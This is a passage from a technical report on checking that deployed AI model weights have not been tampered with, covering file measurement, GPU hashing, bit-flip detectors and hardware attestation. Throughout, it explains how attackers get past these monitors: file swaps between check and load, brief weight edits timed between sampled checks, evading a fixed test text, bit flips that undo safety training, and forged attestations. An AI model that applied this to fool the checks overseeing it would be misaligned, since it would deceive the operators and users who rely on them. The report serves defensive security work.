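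That rule can be slow to apply, because IMA normally hashes a whole file before a program can read it. For large files, IMA can instead use the fs-verity digest, which the kernel can supply immediately.

### Keylime checks the record from outside

Nobody should rely on a compromised machine to report its own condition. Keylime is an open-source system in which one server, called the verifier, monitors many others. Each monitored machine runs a small program called an agent. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the start of the exchange, and the whole check goes like this:

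1. The verifier sends the agent a new random number and a list of TPM registers.
2. The TPM signs the values of those registers together with the random number. This hardware attestation is called a quote.
3. The agent returns the quote with the IMA log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, so that an intruder can't send an old quote from before the break-in.
5. It recomputes register 10 from the log and compares the result with the quote.
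6. It looks up every digest from the log in a list of approved files.

Keylime also checks that the TPM's certificate comes from a known manufacturer. Otherwise, an intruder could imitate a TPM in software and sign whatever values the verifier expected. The TPM on a rented virtual machine is usually software too, and Red Hat warns that it is only as trustworthy as the host computer, which the cloud operator controls.

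In Red Hat's example of a failed check, someone has run a script called `bad-script.sh`. The verifier's log shows 781 good entries and one file that isn't on the list.

By default, Keylime waits two seconds between checks, but some TPMs take longer than that to produce a quote. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) describes a similar system that checks whether players of online games are running cheating software. On a desktop computer, one quote took 2.1 seconds. The first check took 15 seconds, mostly to process about 8,000 log entries, and later checks took about three seconds.

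They also attacked a demonstration game in six ways. The system detected an altered program file, an edited log, an old quote and a software imitation of a TPM. It missed both attacks on memory. In one, they used a debugging tool to overwrite part of the running game, and in the other, they placed new code in memory without any file. In a separate test, they ran five scripted kinds of tampering 100 times each. The system detected all 500 cases, but repeating the same scripted attack adds little evidence about other attacks.

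### What gets past these checks

These tools miss the two attacks because they all examine files. According to its documentation, IMA doesn't cover changes to memory after a program has opened the file, and fs-verity doesn't check data again while the kernel keeps it in memory. The tools therefore don't detect a flipped bit in a GPU's copy of the weights.

An attacker may be able to run code without changing any file or starting a new program. If the serving program has a bug that lets a specially written request run code inside it, the attacker's code runs as part of an approved program whose digest is already in the log, so the log doesn't change.

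Scripts are hard to check because the kernel treats them as data. When someone passes a Python script to the Python interpreter, a rule that covers only programs records the interpreter and not the script. Newer versions of Linux let an interpreter have the kernel check a script before running it, but each interpreter has to support this. Prompt templates are harder still, because a rule can cover the template file but the kernel can't detect that the file affects the model's behaviour. A system prompt stored in a database on another machine doesn't appear in the log.

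An attacker who controls the kernel can defeat most of these checks. *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for checking software in phones and similar devices, notes that IMA and its many extensions all depend on a correct kernel. Sasaki and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the kernel after it starts. GPUBreach and GPUThor both gained full control of the host computer, so this assumption can fail on a machine with a vulnerable graphics card. The attacker can't remove earlier measurements from the TPM but can stop the kernel from adding new ones. The log and register 10 then still match, the TPM still signs the quote, and Keylime reports a healthy machine.

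| Check | When it happens | On a mismatch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | At power-on | The software doesn't start | Old signed versions, anything after start-up |
| Measured boot | At power-on | Recorded for a verifier | Everything, if nobody compares the record |
| dm-verity | At every read from the disk | The read fails | Changes in memory |
| fs-verity | At every read of a protected file from disk | The read fails | Changes in memory, replacement files if the loader doesn't compare digests |
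| IMA | When a program first opens or runs a file | Recorded, or access refused | Changes in memory, files outside the rules |
| Keylime | Every few seconds | An alarm | Whatever IMA doesn't record, files on its list of exclusions |

The tool that creates Keylime's list of approved files leaves out several directories by default, including `/tmp`, `/var` and `/mnt`, because their contents change so often. A model on a storage volume under `/mnt` is therefore excluded even if IMA measures it. An attacker can also run a program from an excluded directory and then move it elsewhere on the same file system. IMA has already measured the program, so it doesn't add an entry for the new location. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found five ways to avoid detection by Keylime and IMA.

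### Modelstamp checks the libraries too

A model's files can stay the same while the software around them changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python library that checks both just before loading. When someone saves a model, the library writes a manifest with the model's SHA-256 digest, the Python version, the platform and the versions of up to nine common libraries. Before loading the model, it compares the manifest with the current state. Checking first matters for formats such as pickle, which can run code during loading, because a changed file could do harm before a later check detected it.

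Modelstamp compares only the libraries that a particular kind of model is likely to use, so it doesn't warn people about every update. Dhekne tested this with 14 combinations of old and new software, and all 14 results were as expected. Updating scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 produced a report for a model that used it, while changes to six unrelated packages produced none.

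Eight further tests involved tampering, and Modelstamp accepted the change in four of them:

- Someone replaced both the model and its unsigned manifest.
- Someone edited the description of the model in an unsigned manifest.
- Someone with the secret key signed a different model.
- Someone brought back an older model with its valid manifest.

Dhekne had predicted all four. The optional signature uses a single secret key that the person saving the model shares with everyone who checks it, so anyone who can verify a manifest can also forge one. OMS signatures don't have this weakness, because verifying them requires only the public key.

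Modelstamp's library check is of little use for language models so far. It doesn't track GPU drivers or PyTorch, which many of these models run on. It also compares only the libraries' version numbers, not their contents, so it would accept a library with a backdoor if the attacker kept the version number the same. IMA's measurements of code libraries could detect the altered library.

By default, Modelstamp does not load a model if its digest is wrong, but a changed library version only produces a warning. This suits a researcher who is there to read the warning, since most updates are harmless. On a server, where nobody may read it, the setting that stops loading in both cases seems safer.

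### How often to check a 131 GB model

Modelstamp needed 3.334 seconds to verify a file of 1 GiB, and its speed was close to 310 MiB per second for every size Dhekne tried. A 131 GB model is about 125,000 MiB, so the check would take

125,000 / 310 ≈ 403 seconds

or just under seven minutes. The test files were already in the computer's main memory, so a slow disk would add to this. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that one processor core does all the hashing. Eight cores working on separate pieces could finish in about 50 seconds if the disk can deliver 2.6 GB per second, which a fast solid-state drive can. Hashing on the GPU is another option.

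A seven-minute delay hardly matters for a service that restarts once a month, but it is a bigger problem for one that adds servers whenever demand rises, because each new server would start seven minutes late. With 20 starts a day, expensive GPUs would sit idle for more than two hours. A company may then be tempted to skip the check, so a faster method also makes companies more likely to run it.

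Checking files on a schedule doesn't delay anything, and hourly checks would keep one core busy about 11% of the time. Hourly checks would have found the altered tokenizer on day 12, eight days before the service loaded it. But if the service had crashed and restarted within minutes of the change, it would have loaded the altered file before the next check.

Checking on each read leaves no such interval. fs-verity still has to hash all 131 GB, but it does so while the model loads instead of in a separate pass beforehand. After that it does no more hashing until the service reads the files again. The best choice for most services is probably to use fs-verity and compare digests at every start. Scheduled checks are still useful for models on network storage, and for finding a damaged file before a restart depends on it.

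### When a check fails

When a check fails, dm-verity normally blocks only the affected read, but an administrator can set it to log the failure and continue, restart the machine, or halt it. Logging alone is useful for testing, but it lets programs use the altered data.

Restarting at once is also a poor choice if the cause might be an attack. It clears the TPM registers, the IMA log and anything the attacker left in memory, and the machine may start again from the same altered disk. A better sequence for a model server is:

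1. Stop sending it requests and disconnect it from the network, but leave it running.
2. Copy its memory, logs, latest quote and altered files to another machine.
3. Start the service on a different server, from a copy of the model that matches the signed manifest.
4. Work out when the change happened and which answers it could have affected.

Keylime can do part of the first step automatically. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), it detected an unapproved script in under a second and could then revoke the server's keys for the network and the encrypted disk. For the last step, Keylime records when the server last passed a check, which was two seconds before the failure in Red Hat's example. That narrows down when a program first ran, but the file may have been on the disk for much longer. IMA's audit entries can show which user and program opened the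 file.

Many alarms will be false. Red Hat warns that any kernel or system update makes a machine fail Keylime's strict check of the boot process, and Ruffin and colleagues also got false alarms from unexpected updates. Staff can avoid these alarms by adding the new digests to the approved list before they install an update. They can also try the update on a few servers first, so that a mistake in the list doesn't stop the whole service at once.

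Signatures on individual files make this easier. *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI* describes an option in Fedora, a version of Linux, that adds the distributor's signature to every file in a package and renews it with each update. IMA can include these signatures in its log, so a verifier can recognise a genuine Fedora file without having its digest on a list. But accepting files by signature also lets in outdated Fedora files. It therefore makes sense to use signatures for operating-system files, since there are thousands of them and they change often, and to approve each model release by its exact digest.

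False alarms in Keylime also need a quick response, because the verifier in Red Hat's example stops polling a machine after it fails a check. If staff assume an update caused the alarm and leave it for later, an attacker can use the machine in the meantime without setting off another alarm.

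## How can weights in GPU memory be checked again, and at what cost?

File checks such as fs-verity can't detect a change to the copy of a model in GPU memory. To detect such a change, a program has to read the weights there and compare them with a record of what they should be.

### Why the manifest's digests don't fit

Loading often changes the weights on purpose, so the bytes in memory may bear little resemblance to the file. A serving program may convert 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, quantise the weights, add an adapter into them, or split the model across several GPUs. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) goes further and mixes a layer's weights with one another before rounding them, so that a single flipped bit does less damage. This method doesn't detect tampering, and it slows prompt processing by 5% to 14% on an Nvidia H200.

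The reference digests therefore have to come from a loaded copy. A server could compute its own digests just after loading, but any tampering during loading would then become part of the reference. It is safer to verify Ada's signature on a separate, well-protected machine, load the model there with the same software and settings, and sign the digests of the result. This works only if loading produces identical bytes every time, so a company with two types of GPU may need a separate list of digests for each.

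*BridgeHammer* (2026) shows why it matters when weights are checked. The attack flips bits after a program has loaded the weights and before it computes its first answer, on an Intel processor whose built-in GPU shares the main memory. As a defence, the researchers hashed the weights in that interval and compared the result with a digest made beforehand. This took 206 milliseconds for a 24.3 MiB model. At that speed, a 131 GB model would take about 18 minutes. They ran the check only once per deployment, so it would miss bits flipped later.

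### Hashing on the GPU

A GPU has thousands of small processing units, but they can't split the work of hashing one long file with ordinary SHA-256, which processes its input in order. A Merkle tree lets them split the work because its blocks can be hashed separately. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system in which each GPU thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes. The threads then hash the digests in pairs until only the root is left, and the program checks the root against a signed value.

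In tests on five models, the largest being GPT2-XL with 1.6 billion weights, the fastest version of the hashing code on an RTX A6000 was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. Many CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, the default for signing models, and for that hash the A6000 was at most about 30 times as fast. An A100, a data-centre GPU, was 52 times as fast on GPT2-XL.

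Hashing the 131 GB model was estimated earlier to take 403 seconds on one CPU core. If the 52-fold speedup carried over, one A100 would take about eight seconds. The model is too big for one A100's memory, but two could each hash half of it in about four seconds. If they did no other work meanwhile, a check every minute would use more than 6% of their time, and a check every hour about 0.1%. These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different CPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing without other requests running on the GPU.

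Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. The PyTorch library puts each layer wherever the GPU has room, so the simplest version of Sentry first copies all the layers into one continuous block, which doubles the memory needed. The fastest version looks up where each layer is and hashes it there. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version took 54 MB of extra memory instead of 8.6 GB.

Sentry can also add the blocks' digests together instead of hashing them in pairs in a Merkle tree. This "lattice hash" ran up to 500 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU, and when one block changes, a program only has to subtract the old digest and add the new one. But adding digests allows an attack that doesn't work on a Merkle tree. Someone who prepares several versions of many blocks can search for a combination with the right total. With Sentry's 512-bit total and a model of a million blocks, a known search method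 needs roughly 2⁴⁵ steps, which is within reach of a determined attacker.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to detect tampering before a model reaches GPU memory, but the same code could run again later. Even an attacker who knows how the Merkle version works can't alter a weight without changing the root, so they would have to attack the reference or the checking program instead. Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory when a maker signs a model. That seems unwise on an A6000, where GPUBreach gained access to all of the GPU's memory.

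### Intel's plan to add hardware attestation

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel's research laboratory, proposes extending a trusted execution environment from the CPU to the GPU. The GPU would hash the weights where it uses them, and the hardware would sign the digest so that a remote verifier could check both the model and the machine. If a model is split across several GPUs, each would hash its own part, and a Merkle tree would combine the hashes.

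Only part of this existed in October 2025. The paper presents hashing code for Intel GPUs and lists the speed-up and PyTorch integration as available. It lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's technology for linking a trusted execution environment to devices such as GPUs. The paper states that the time to check a 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, but unlike Gan and Ghodsi, it gives no timings for particular models.

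The example code falls short of the design too. It reads a model file, hashes it, and then opens the file again to load it into CPU memory. Someone could swap the file between the two reads, as with Thistle's loader, and the digest doesn't cover the copy the GPU later uses.

### Data that the service creates as it runs

A reference made when the weights are loaded can't cover data created later, such as the KV cache. When many requests start with the same system prompt, a serving program can process the prompt once and keep the results in this cache in GPU memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that one flipped bit in a shared block kept affecting answers through all 100 requests that followed. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the altered answers still read normally.

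The researchers added a check to vLLM, a popular serving program. It hashes each block once it is complete, hashes it again before every reuse, and recomputes the block if the hashes differ. The check caught all 120 flips they injected, with no measurable slowdown. However, they tested it on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On most servers, the program would have to copy about 2.25 MiB to the CPU for every block it reuses. A flip that occurs after the check but before the GPU uses the block would still affect that round of answers. The vLLM maintainers declined the code because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

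### RADAR's two-bit checksums

Some methods use fewer resources by looking for the kind of damage that bit flips cause, rather than proving that every byte is correct. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) does this for image models with 8-bit weights. It adds up the weights in each group and stores two bits of the sum, chosen because flipping a weight's top bit changes the sum by 128.

Suppose a group contains the weights 20, −5 and 13, which add up to 28. Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns 20 into −108, so the sum becomes −100 and no longer matches the two stored bits. An attacker who knows the method can also flip the top bit of −5, which turns it into 123 and brings the sum back to 28.

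To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If it subtracts the second weight, the same two flips change the sum from 38 to −218, which no longer matches the stored bits. RADAR also groups weights that are far apart in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which ones share a sum.

On the model ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips and set the affected groups of weights to zero. This raised accuracy from 0.18% to more than 60%, compared with about 70% before the attack. In a simulation, the check added less than 2% to the running time.

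Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but not the key. Pairs of flips meant to cancel out didn't help them much. Flips of the second-highest bit were harder to detect, but the attacker needed about 30 of them to do the damage of 10 flips of the highest bit, and storing a third bit per group made them as easy to detect. An attacker who can write any value is a more serious problem. With only two bits stored per group, about one in four random changes would pass the check, and an attacker with the key could make every change pass.

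### LM-Fix tests the model after every answer

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, check a language model by running it on a fixed test text:

1. Before deployment, a clean copy of the model processes the text and produces one token (a word or part of a word). LM-Fix stores the numbers that the last layer produced just before the model chose that token, which take up less than a kilobyte.
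2. After each user's prompt, but before the user gets the answer, the model processes the test text again.
3. If any number differs from the stored one, LM-Fix holds back the answer and starts a repair.

A changed weight usually changes its layer's output, and the later layers pass the difference on. A longer text is better at revealing the change because more varied numbers pass through each weight, so rounding is less likely to hide it. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested 500,000 random single-bit flips on each of ten models. The table shows the share of flips that LM-Fix detected in four of these models, with the slowdown in brackets.

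| Test length | Phi 4 mini, 8-bit | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | Llama 2 13B, 16-bit | Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 34.8% (0.5%) | 18.9% (0.5%) | 24.3% (0.4%) | 47.6% (0.5%) |
| 200 tokens | 99.8% (1.4%) | 93.6% (4.0%) | 91.1% (1.0%) | 96.6% (7.7%) |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.9% (4.5%) | 98.1% (17.0%) | 97.7% (3.5%) | 98.9% (28.9%) |

The paper's headline figures are detection of up to 99% and a slowdown of about 1% to 7.7%, but most of the models don't achieve both at once. That slowdown is for 200 tokens, and with that many, only Phi 4 mini exceeds 99% detection. With 1,000 tokens, the other nine models reach 96.8% to 99.2% detection, but the slowdown rises to between 3.5% and 28.9%.

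Most of the missed flips were in the least important bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. Repeating the test wouldn't find them, because it always uses the same text. LM-Fix also needs the GPU to produce exactly the same numbers every time. In the KV-cache experiments, recomputing the same data sometimes gave slightly different results even when there was no fault, so a busy service might get false alarms unless it always ran the test in the same way.

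To repair a model, LM-Fix first clears the processor's cache, in case the error is there. If the test still fails, it compares each layer's output with a stored value to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to a row and a column. It then calculates the weight's error from the error in the output. For example, if the test multiplies the damaged weight by 3 and the output is 12 too high, the weight is 4 too high. To avoid rounding errors, LM-Fix does this calculation with the weights' bits read as whole numbers. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model, and uses extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's.

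*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes another way to find the damaged part. Replacing that part from a clean copy restores full accuracy. Without a clean copy, weakening the damaged part's influence recovers more than 80% of the lost performance. Quick repairs suit accidental faults, but after an attack it is safer to take the server out of service, as after a failed file check, because the attacker could change the weights again.

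LM-Fix detected every case of two published attacks that flip between 5 and 25 bits to get past a model's safety training, but neither attack was designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the test text and can write any value to the weights may be able to evade it. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a 200-token text supplies only 200 sets of input values. That leaves at least 3,896 independent ways to change the weights behind each output without affecting the test, apart from rounding. Rounding differences might still reveal the change, since LM-Fix requires an exact match, but Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test this. Keeping the text secret and changing it often would make the attack harder.

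### Error correction inside the weights

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) combines a secret key with error correction. It hides check bits in the least important bits of robust layers, which takes no extra memory, and uses them to repair the sensitive layers whenever the processor reads those weights. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with 12% of the bits in the protected layers flipped. An attacker who knew the error-correcting code needed 23 times as many errors as on an unprotected model to do the same damage.

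These results assume that the layers carrying the check bits stay intact. Protecting more than about 48% of a model would take more check bits than those layers can hold. The fast checker is a circuit design that no GPU contains yet. Hiding the check bits changes the weights, so the maker has to do it before signing the model.

### Checking a few blocks at a time

A company that doesn't want to hash the whole model at once can check part of it every minute. Suppose it divides the 131 GB model into 100,000 blocks and hashes 1,000 of them, chosen at random, each minute. That is only about 22 MB per second, a tiny load for a GPU. If one block has changed, the chance of finding it is 1% a minute, and over an hour it is

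1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

It takes about five hours to reach 95%. The odds improve quickly if more blocks have changed:

| Altered blocks | Found within a minute | Found within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost certainly |

Random checks would therefore expose a completely different model in the first minute but could take hours to find one flipped bit. Checking all the blocks in a fixed order takes the same work and finds any lasting change within 100 minutes, but an attacker who knows the order can restore the original weights just before the check reaches them. Using a new secret order for each round prevents this, though a change can then go undetected for almost 200 minutes if its block comes first in one round and last in the next.

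A brief change can escape all of these schedules. An attacker with write access might alter a block for five seconds, long enough to affect one answer, and then restore it. Random checks would catch this about once in 1,200 attempts. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out that repeated checks always leave gaps, and gives a simple example in which closing them takes almost 80% of the processor's time. Rowhammer attackers have less control over how long a change lasts, because a weak bit normally flips in only one direction.

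*SMARM+* (2026) discusses a related problem in small devices, where malware moves around in memory to avoid the check. If the malware fits in one block and the order in which blocks are checked is secret, it escapes a single sweep about 37% of the time. Seven sweeps reduce this to less than 0.1%. But that malware has to stay somewhere in the device's memory, whereas an attacker who alters weights can restore the originals and keep the altered ones on another computer, where later sweeps won't find them.

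RADAR and SANAI avoid the gap by checking weights as the processor reads them for a calculation. Cryptographic hashing is too slow for this in a large language model, because the processor typically reads most of the model's weights for every token it generates.

### Who checks the checker?

An attacker who controls the GPU can alter the checking program so that it always returns the right digest. A verifier on another machine can make this harder by choosing which blocks of weights to check and having the program hash them with a fresh random number, so that it can't reuse a stored digest. But the altered program could still read those blocks from a clean copy of the model, such as the one on disk.

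*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses timing to detect malicious code that redirects a check's reads to a clean copy. A program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random number it has just received. A verifier in a trusted execution environment on the CPU compares the checksum and the time taken with the expected values. The program is as fast as its designers could make it and keeps the whole GPU busy, so the extra instructions needed to redirect reads cause a measurable delay. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the program hashes the code that the user wants to run and starts it.

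The method has been shown to work on an A100. The verifier has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed, and the GPU can't answer requests during the test, so the method suits start-up better than constant monitoring. It also relies on the GPU's driver being genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a hardware attestation from Nvidia GPUs that identifies the firmware and driver, but the program that hashes the weights would still need to be checked separately.

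## Can hardware prove which model is running?

The program that checks a model could itself be tampered with. One safeguard is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the rest of the computer can't reach, and have the processor sign a statement identifying the program. Suppose a hospital sends questions to `tiny-model` on a rented server. The hospital knows from Ada's signature that the genuine model has the root digest e41b…, but an employee of the cloud company that controls the server could load a different model. The processor's signed statement, called a hardware attestation, is meant to let the hospital detect this remotely.

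### What the hardware isolates

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists three features of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Software outside the TEE can't read or write the code and data inside, the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, and the TEE can prove to a remote party which program it is running. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (VM), called a confidential VM, from the hypervisor, the program that controls the virtual machines on a host computer. Confidential VMs suit AI better because a model server needs an operating system, libraries and drivers.

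A large model's weights are in GPU memory most of the time, so protecting the CPU's memory isn't enough. Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU has a confidential-computing mode for this purpose. The confidential VM typically verifies the GPU first and then treats it as part of the protected area (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*). Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model this way slowed it by less than 7%. Purely cryptographic methods of keeping the data private don't depend on trusting a chip, but they can take hundreds of seconds per token.

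The disk and the network are outside the TEE. Shiina and colleagues note that data on disk needs its own encryption and integrity checks. They also note that a TEE doesn't guarantee availability, so the cloud company can still switch the service off.

### One attestation from start to finish

With invented values, the hospital's check goes like this:

1. The cloud company starts the confidential VM. Trusted firmware in the processor hashes the VM's initial memory, which gives the launch measurement, 4d7a….
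2. The hospital's verifier sends a fresh random number, 93c1….
3. A program in the VM requests a report. The processor signs the launch measurement, the VM's security settings and a short field that the program fills in, which includes the random number.
4. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and settings, also tied to 93c1….
5. The verifier checks both signatures. For each one it follows a chain of certificates up to the chip's maker and makes sure that the maker hasn't revoked any of them.
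6. It compares the random number, measurement, firmware and settings with the values it expects.

Unlike measured boot, this process doesn't measure the host's operating system or hypervisor, because the hospital doesn't have to trust them. The settings matter as much as the measurement, because a VM with debugging on can have the right launch measurement while the host reads its memory. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects old reports and any that show disabled security features, unexpected firmware or an unapproved GPU state. If the hospital didn't check the GPU's report, the weights could be on a GPU with its protection turned off.

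The last step is only as reliable as the expected values. If the VM's software is open source and always builds to identical bytes, the hospital can build it and compute 4d7a… itself. For proprietary software, it has to get the value from the developer. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a match then confirms only that a program with this digest is running, not what the program does.

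### How the weights get into the report

The launch measurement normally doesn't cover the model. It covers the memory that the VM starts with, and the weights arrive from disk later. A program that the launch measurement does cover therefore has to hash the weights and put the result in the field it controls. One way is to combine the digest with the random number:

report data = SHA-256(93c1… ‖ e41b…)

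The processor signs whatever the program puts there without checking it. The hospital can rely on e41b… only because 4d7a… identifies a program it trusts to hash the weights correctly. The table shows what happens in different attacks.

| What the attacker does | Launch measurement | Weight digest | Does the hospital accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the weights on disk before the VM starts | 4d7a… | **91b0…** | No |
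| Also alters the program so that it always reports e41b… | **c25e…** | e41b… | No |
| Sends yesterday's genuine report again | 4d7a… | e41b… | No, because the random number is old |
| Swaps the file after the program hashes it and before it loads it | 4d7a… | e41b… | Yes |
| Takes over the serving program through a bug and alters the weights | 4d7a… | e41b… | Yes |

The fourth attack works only if the program reads the file twice, as Thistle's loader and Intel's example code do. Moving such a program into a TEE doesn't prevent the attack, because the disk is still outside the TEE. To avoid the problem, weights need the same checks that Duddu and He use for users' private inputs. Duddu and He hash the copy that is already in protected memory, and for data too large to keep there, they check each part against its digest when the program uses it.

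Other methods can also cover the weights. Imamura describes confidential containers, where the report includes the digest of a policy that lists the digests of the container images that may run. If a company packs the weights into the container image, the policy covers them too. The VM can also run IMA, the Linux feature that logs the digests of files, and record the log in a register that the hypervisor can't change. Both methods rely on measured software in the VM to do the checking.

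### Every answer names a model that was hashed once

Duddu and He's system, the Trusted Model Environment, also produces a signed claim for each answer. It hashes together the system prompt, the user's input, the claim about the model and the output, then signs the hash along with a fresh random number. A hospital could keep this claim as evidence that e41b… produced a particular answer under a particular prompt.

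Requesting a hardware report for every answer would be slow, so the system creates a signing key inside the TEE, gets one hardware report that covers the key, and uses the key to sign later claims. It can also put many answers into a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. With 1,024 answers in the tree, each user needs ten digests to check their own answer and learns nothing about the others.

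The system hashes the weights only once, at start-up, and uses that digest in every claim. This saves time, but a claim signed on day 12 contains a new random number and a digest from day 1. The random number proves that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. After start-up, the integrity of the weights depends on the TEE blocking outside access to its memory.

Isolation stops the host's administrators from directly overwriting the weights, but it doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program, because that program runs inside the isolated environment. It may not stop Rowhammer either, although tests of the GPU attacks didn't include the H100's type of memory.

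Hashing the weights again would narrow the gap. A measured program in the TEE could do this every hour on the GPU and include the time of the last check in each claim. The hospital could then reject any claim based on a digest more than an hour old. Based on the earlier estimates for hashing on a GPU, the overhead would be small.

### Four designs from autumn 2026

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) apply the same idea to regulators who want to watch an AI agent work before its release without seeing its weights. One model plans which tools the agent should use, another carries out the plan, and a monitor blocks any step that departs from it. A third model judges whether each step complies with privacy law. The system adds every step to a running digest, similar to a TPM register, and the hardware signs the final value. The regulator also compares the digest of each model's weights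 with the one the developer claimed.

KNOX adds less than 1% to the running time. For each task, it installs filters that restrict what the agent's program may ask the operating system to do. Its hardware report covers how the VM started, so it can't be used to confirm that the right filters are in place later. The researchers suggest recording the filters in one of the registers that track changes during operation, but they haven't built this yet.

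Imamura's design is for proprietary programs, where an outsider can't learn anything about the code from its digest. A public auditing program runs in a TEE, tests the secret code, and gets a hardware report that contains the code's digest and the test results. A second program does the same for the build, linking the source code to the finished program. A verifier can then connect the digest of the running program to the test results without seeing the code.

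Imamura notes that the audited item could also be a model's weights. The hospital could then learn that e41b… passed a certain safety test, even if the maker kept the weights secret and the hospital didn't trust the maker to report the score. This is stronger than an ordinary signed test result. However, the maker can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the hospital has to decide in advance which tests it requires. The prototype currently runs a security scanner on Python code and doesn't yet involve any AI model.

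CORDE, a system that Shiina and colleagues built, controls what happens to users' data. Data may leave the confidential VM only after the system has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason in a log the user can read. Before sending anything, the user checks the measurement of the service that runs the model. None of the design's seven requirements for that service and the log concerns the identity of the weights. The company running the service also supplies the model. If the weights aren't part of the measured software, the company could replace the model without changing anything the user checks.

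| Design | Purpose | Evidence about the weights | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Model Environment | Let several parties compute on private data | Digest from start-up, included in the claim for each answer | Intel TDX and an H100, models of 7 to 9 billion weights |
| KNOX | Let regulators check an agent's actions | Digest for each model the agent uses | Intel TDX and an H100 |
| Attestable Audit | Prove test results for secret code | Possible in principle | Intel SGX, with Python code only |
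| CORDE | Record every disclosure of a user's data | None required | A confidential VM on Microsoft's cloud and an H100 |

The claim that a service runs in a TEE can therefore give quite different levels of assurance against tampering. The hospital would have to ask whether the evidence contains a digest of the weights, which program computed it, and when.

### Releasing the key only to an approved runtime

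A model's maker may also want to control where the model runs. Ada's company could encrypt `tiny-model`, give the encrypted files to a customer, and release the key only to a confidential VM that passes attestation. In NVIDIA's version, the maker builds and signs the VM's software, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer starts the VM. A verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports, and then a key broker, the service that holds the key, sends it to the VM over a secure channel. The VM decrypts the model in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

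This stops the customer from running the model with altered serving code, because altered code has a different measurement and doesn't get the key. Encryption can also reveal changes to the files, but only if the maker chooses a method that checks integrity. Some common methods decrypt an altered file into altered weights without reporting an error.

Key release doesn't protect the hospital from a substitute model. A dishonest operator who can't get the key for `tiny-model` can run another model under the same name, because that model needs no key from Ada. The hospital itself still has to check the attestation and the weight digest.

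The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, puts the release conditions in a file that travels with the model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how it works. The file identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. It is signed by both the maker and the custodian, who runs the key broker. The file can also link to an OMS signature, so that it contains the same digest that Ada signed.

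The runtime must also renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop answering and erase its key. This lets the maker withdraw a flawed release that is already in memory, which ordinary revocation lists can't do. But the measured software itself has to stop and erase the key, and Siddique warns that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. He also notes that approved software with a function for exporting weights can still export them.

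Siddique's public example tests two measurements. The broker releases the key for the approved one and refuses the other, giving the reason. Both attempts use made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and no model loads. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process. The standard's 91 public tests all pass, but they use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic check of the GPU's report.

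The demonstration is therefore evidence that the code follows its own rules, not that the hardware protects the weights. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two companies' clouds. Those runs are better evidence that the process works with real chips, but they don't test how well it resists an attacker.

### Stolen keys and forged measurements

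All of these designs assume that a report with a valid signature is true. Several attacks since October 2025 have broken this assumption, under different conditions.

TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. The device reads only encrypted data, but these processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the attacker can gradually build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values, as Intel (2025) describes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team extracted private signing keys this way, even when an AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor was turned on.

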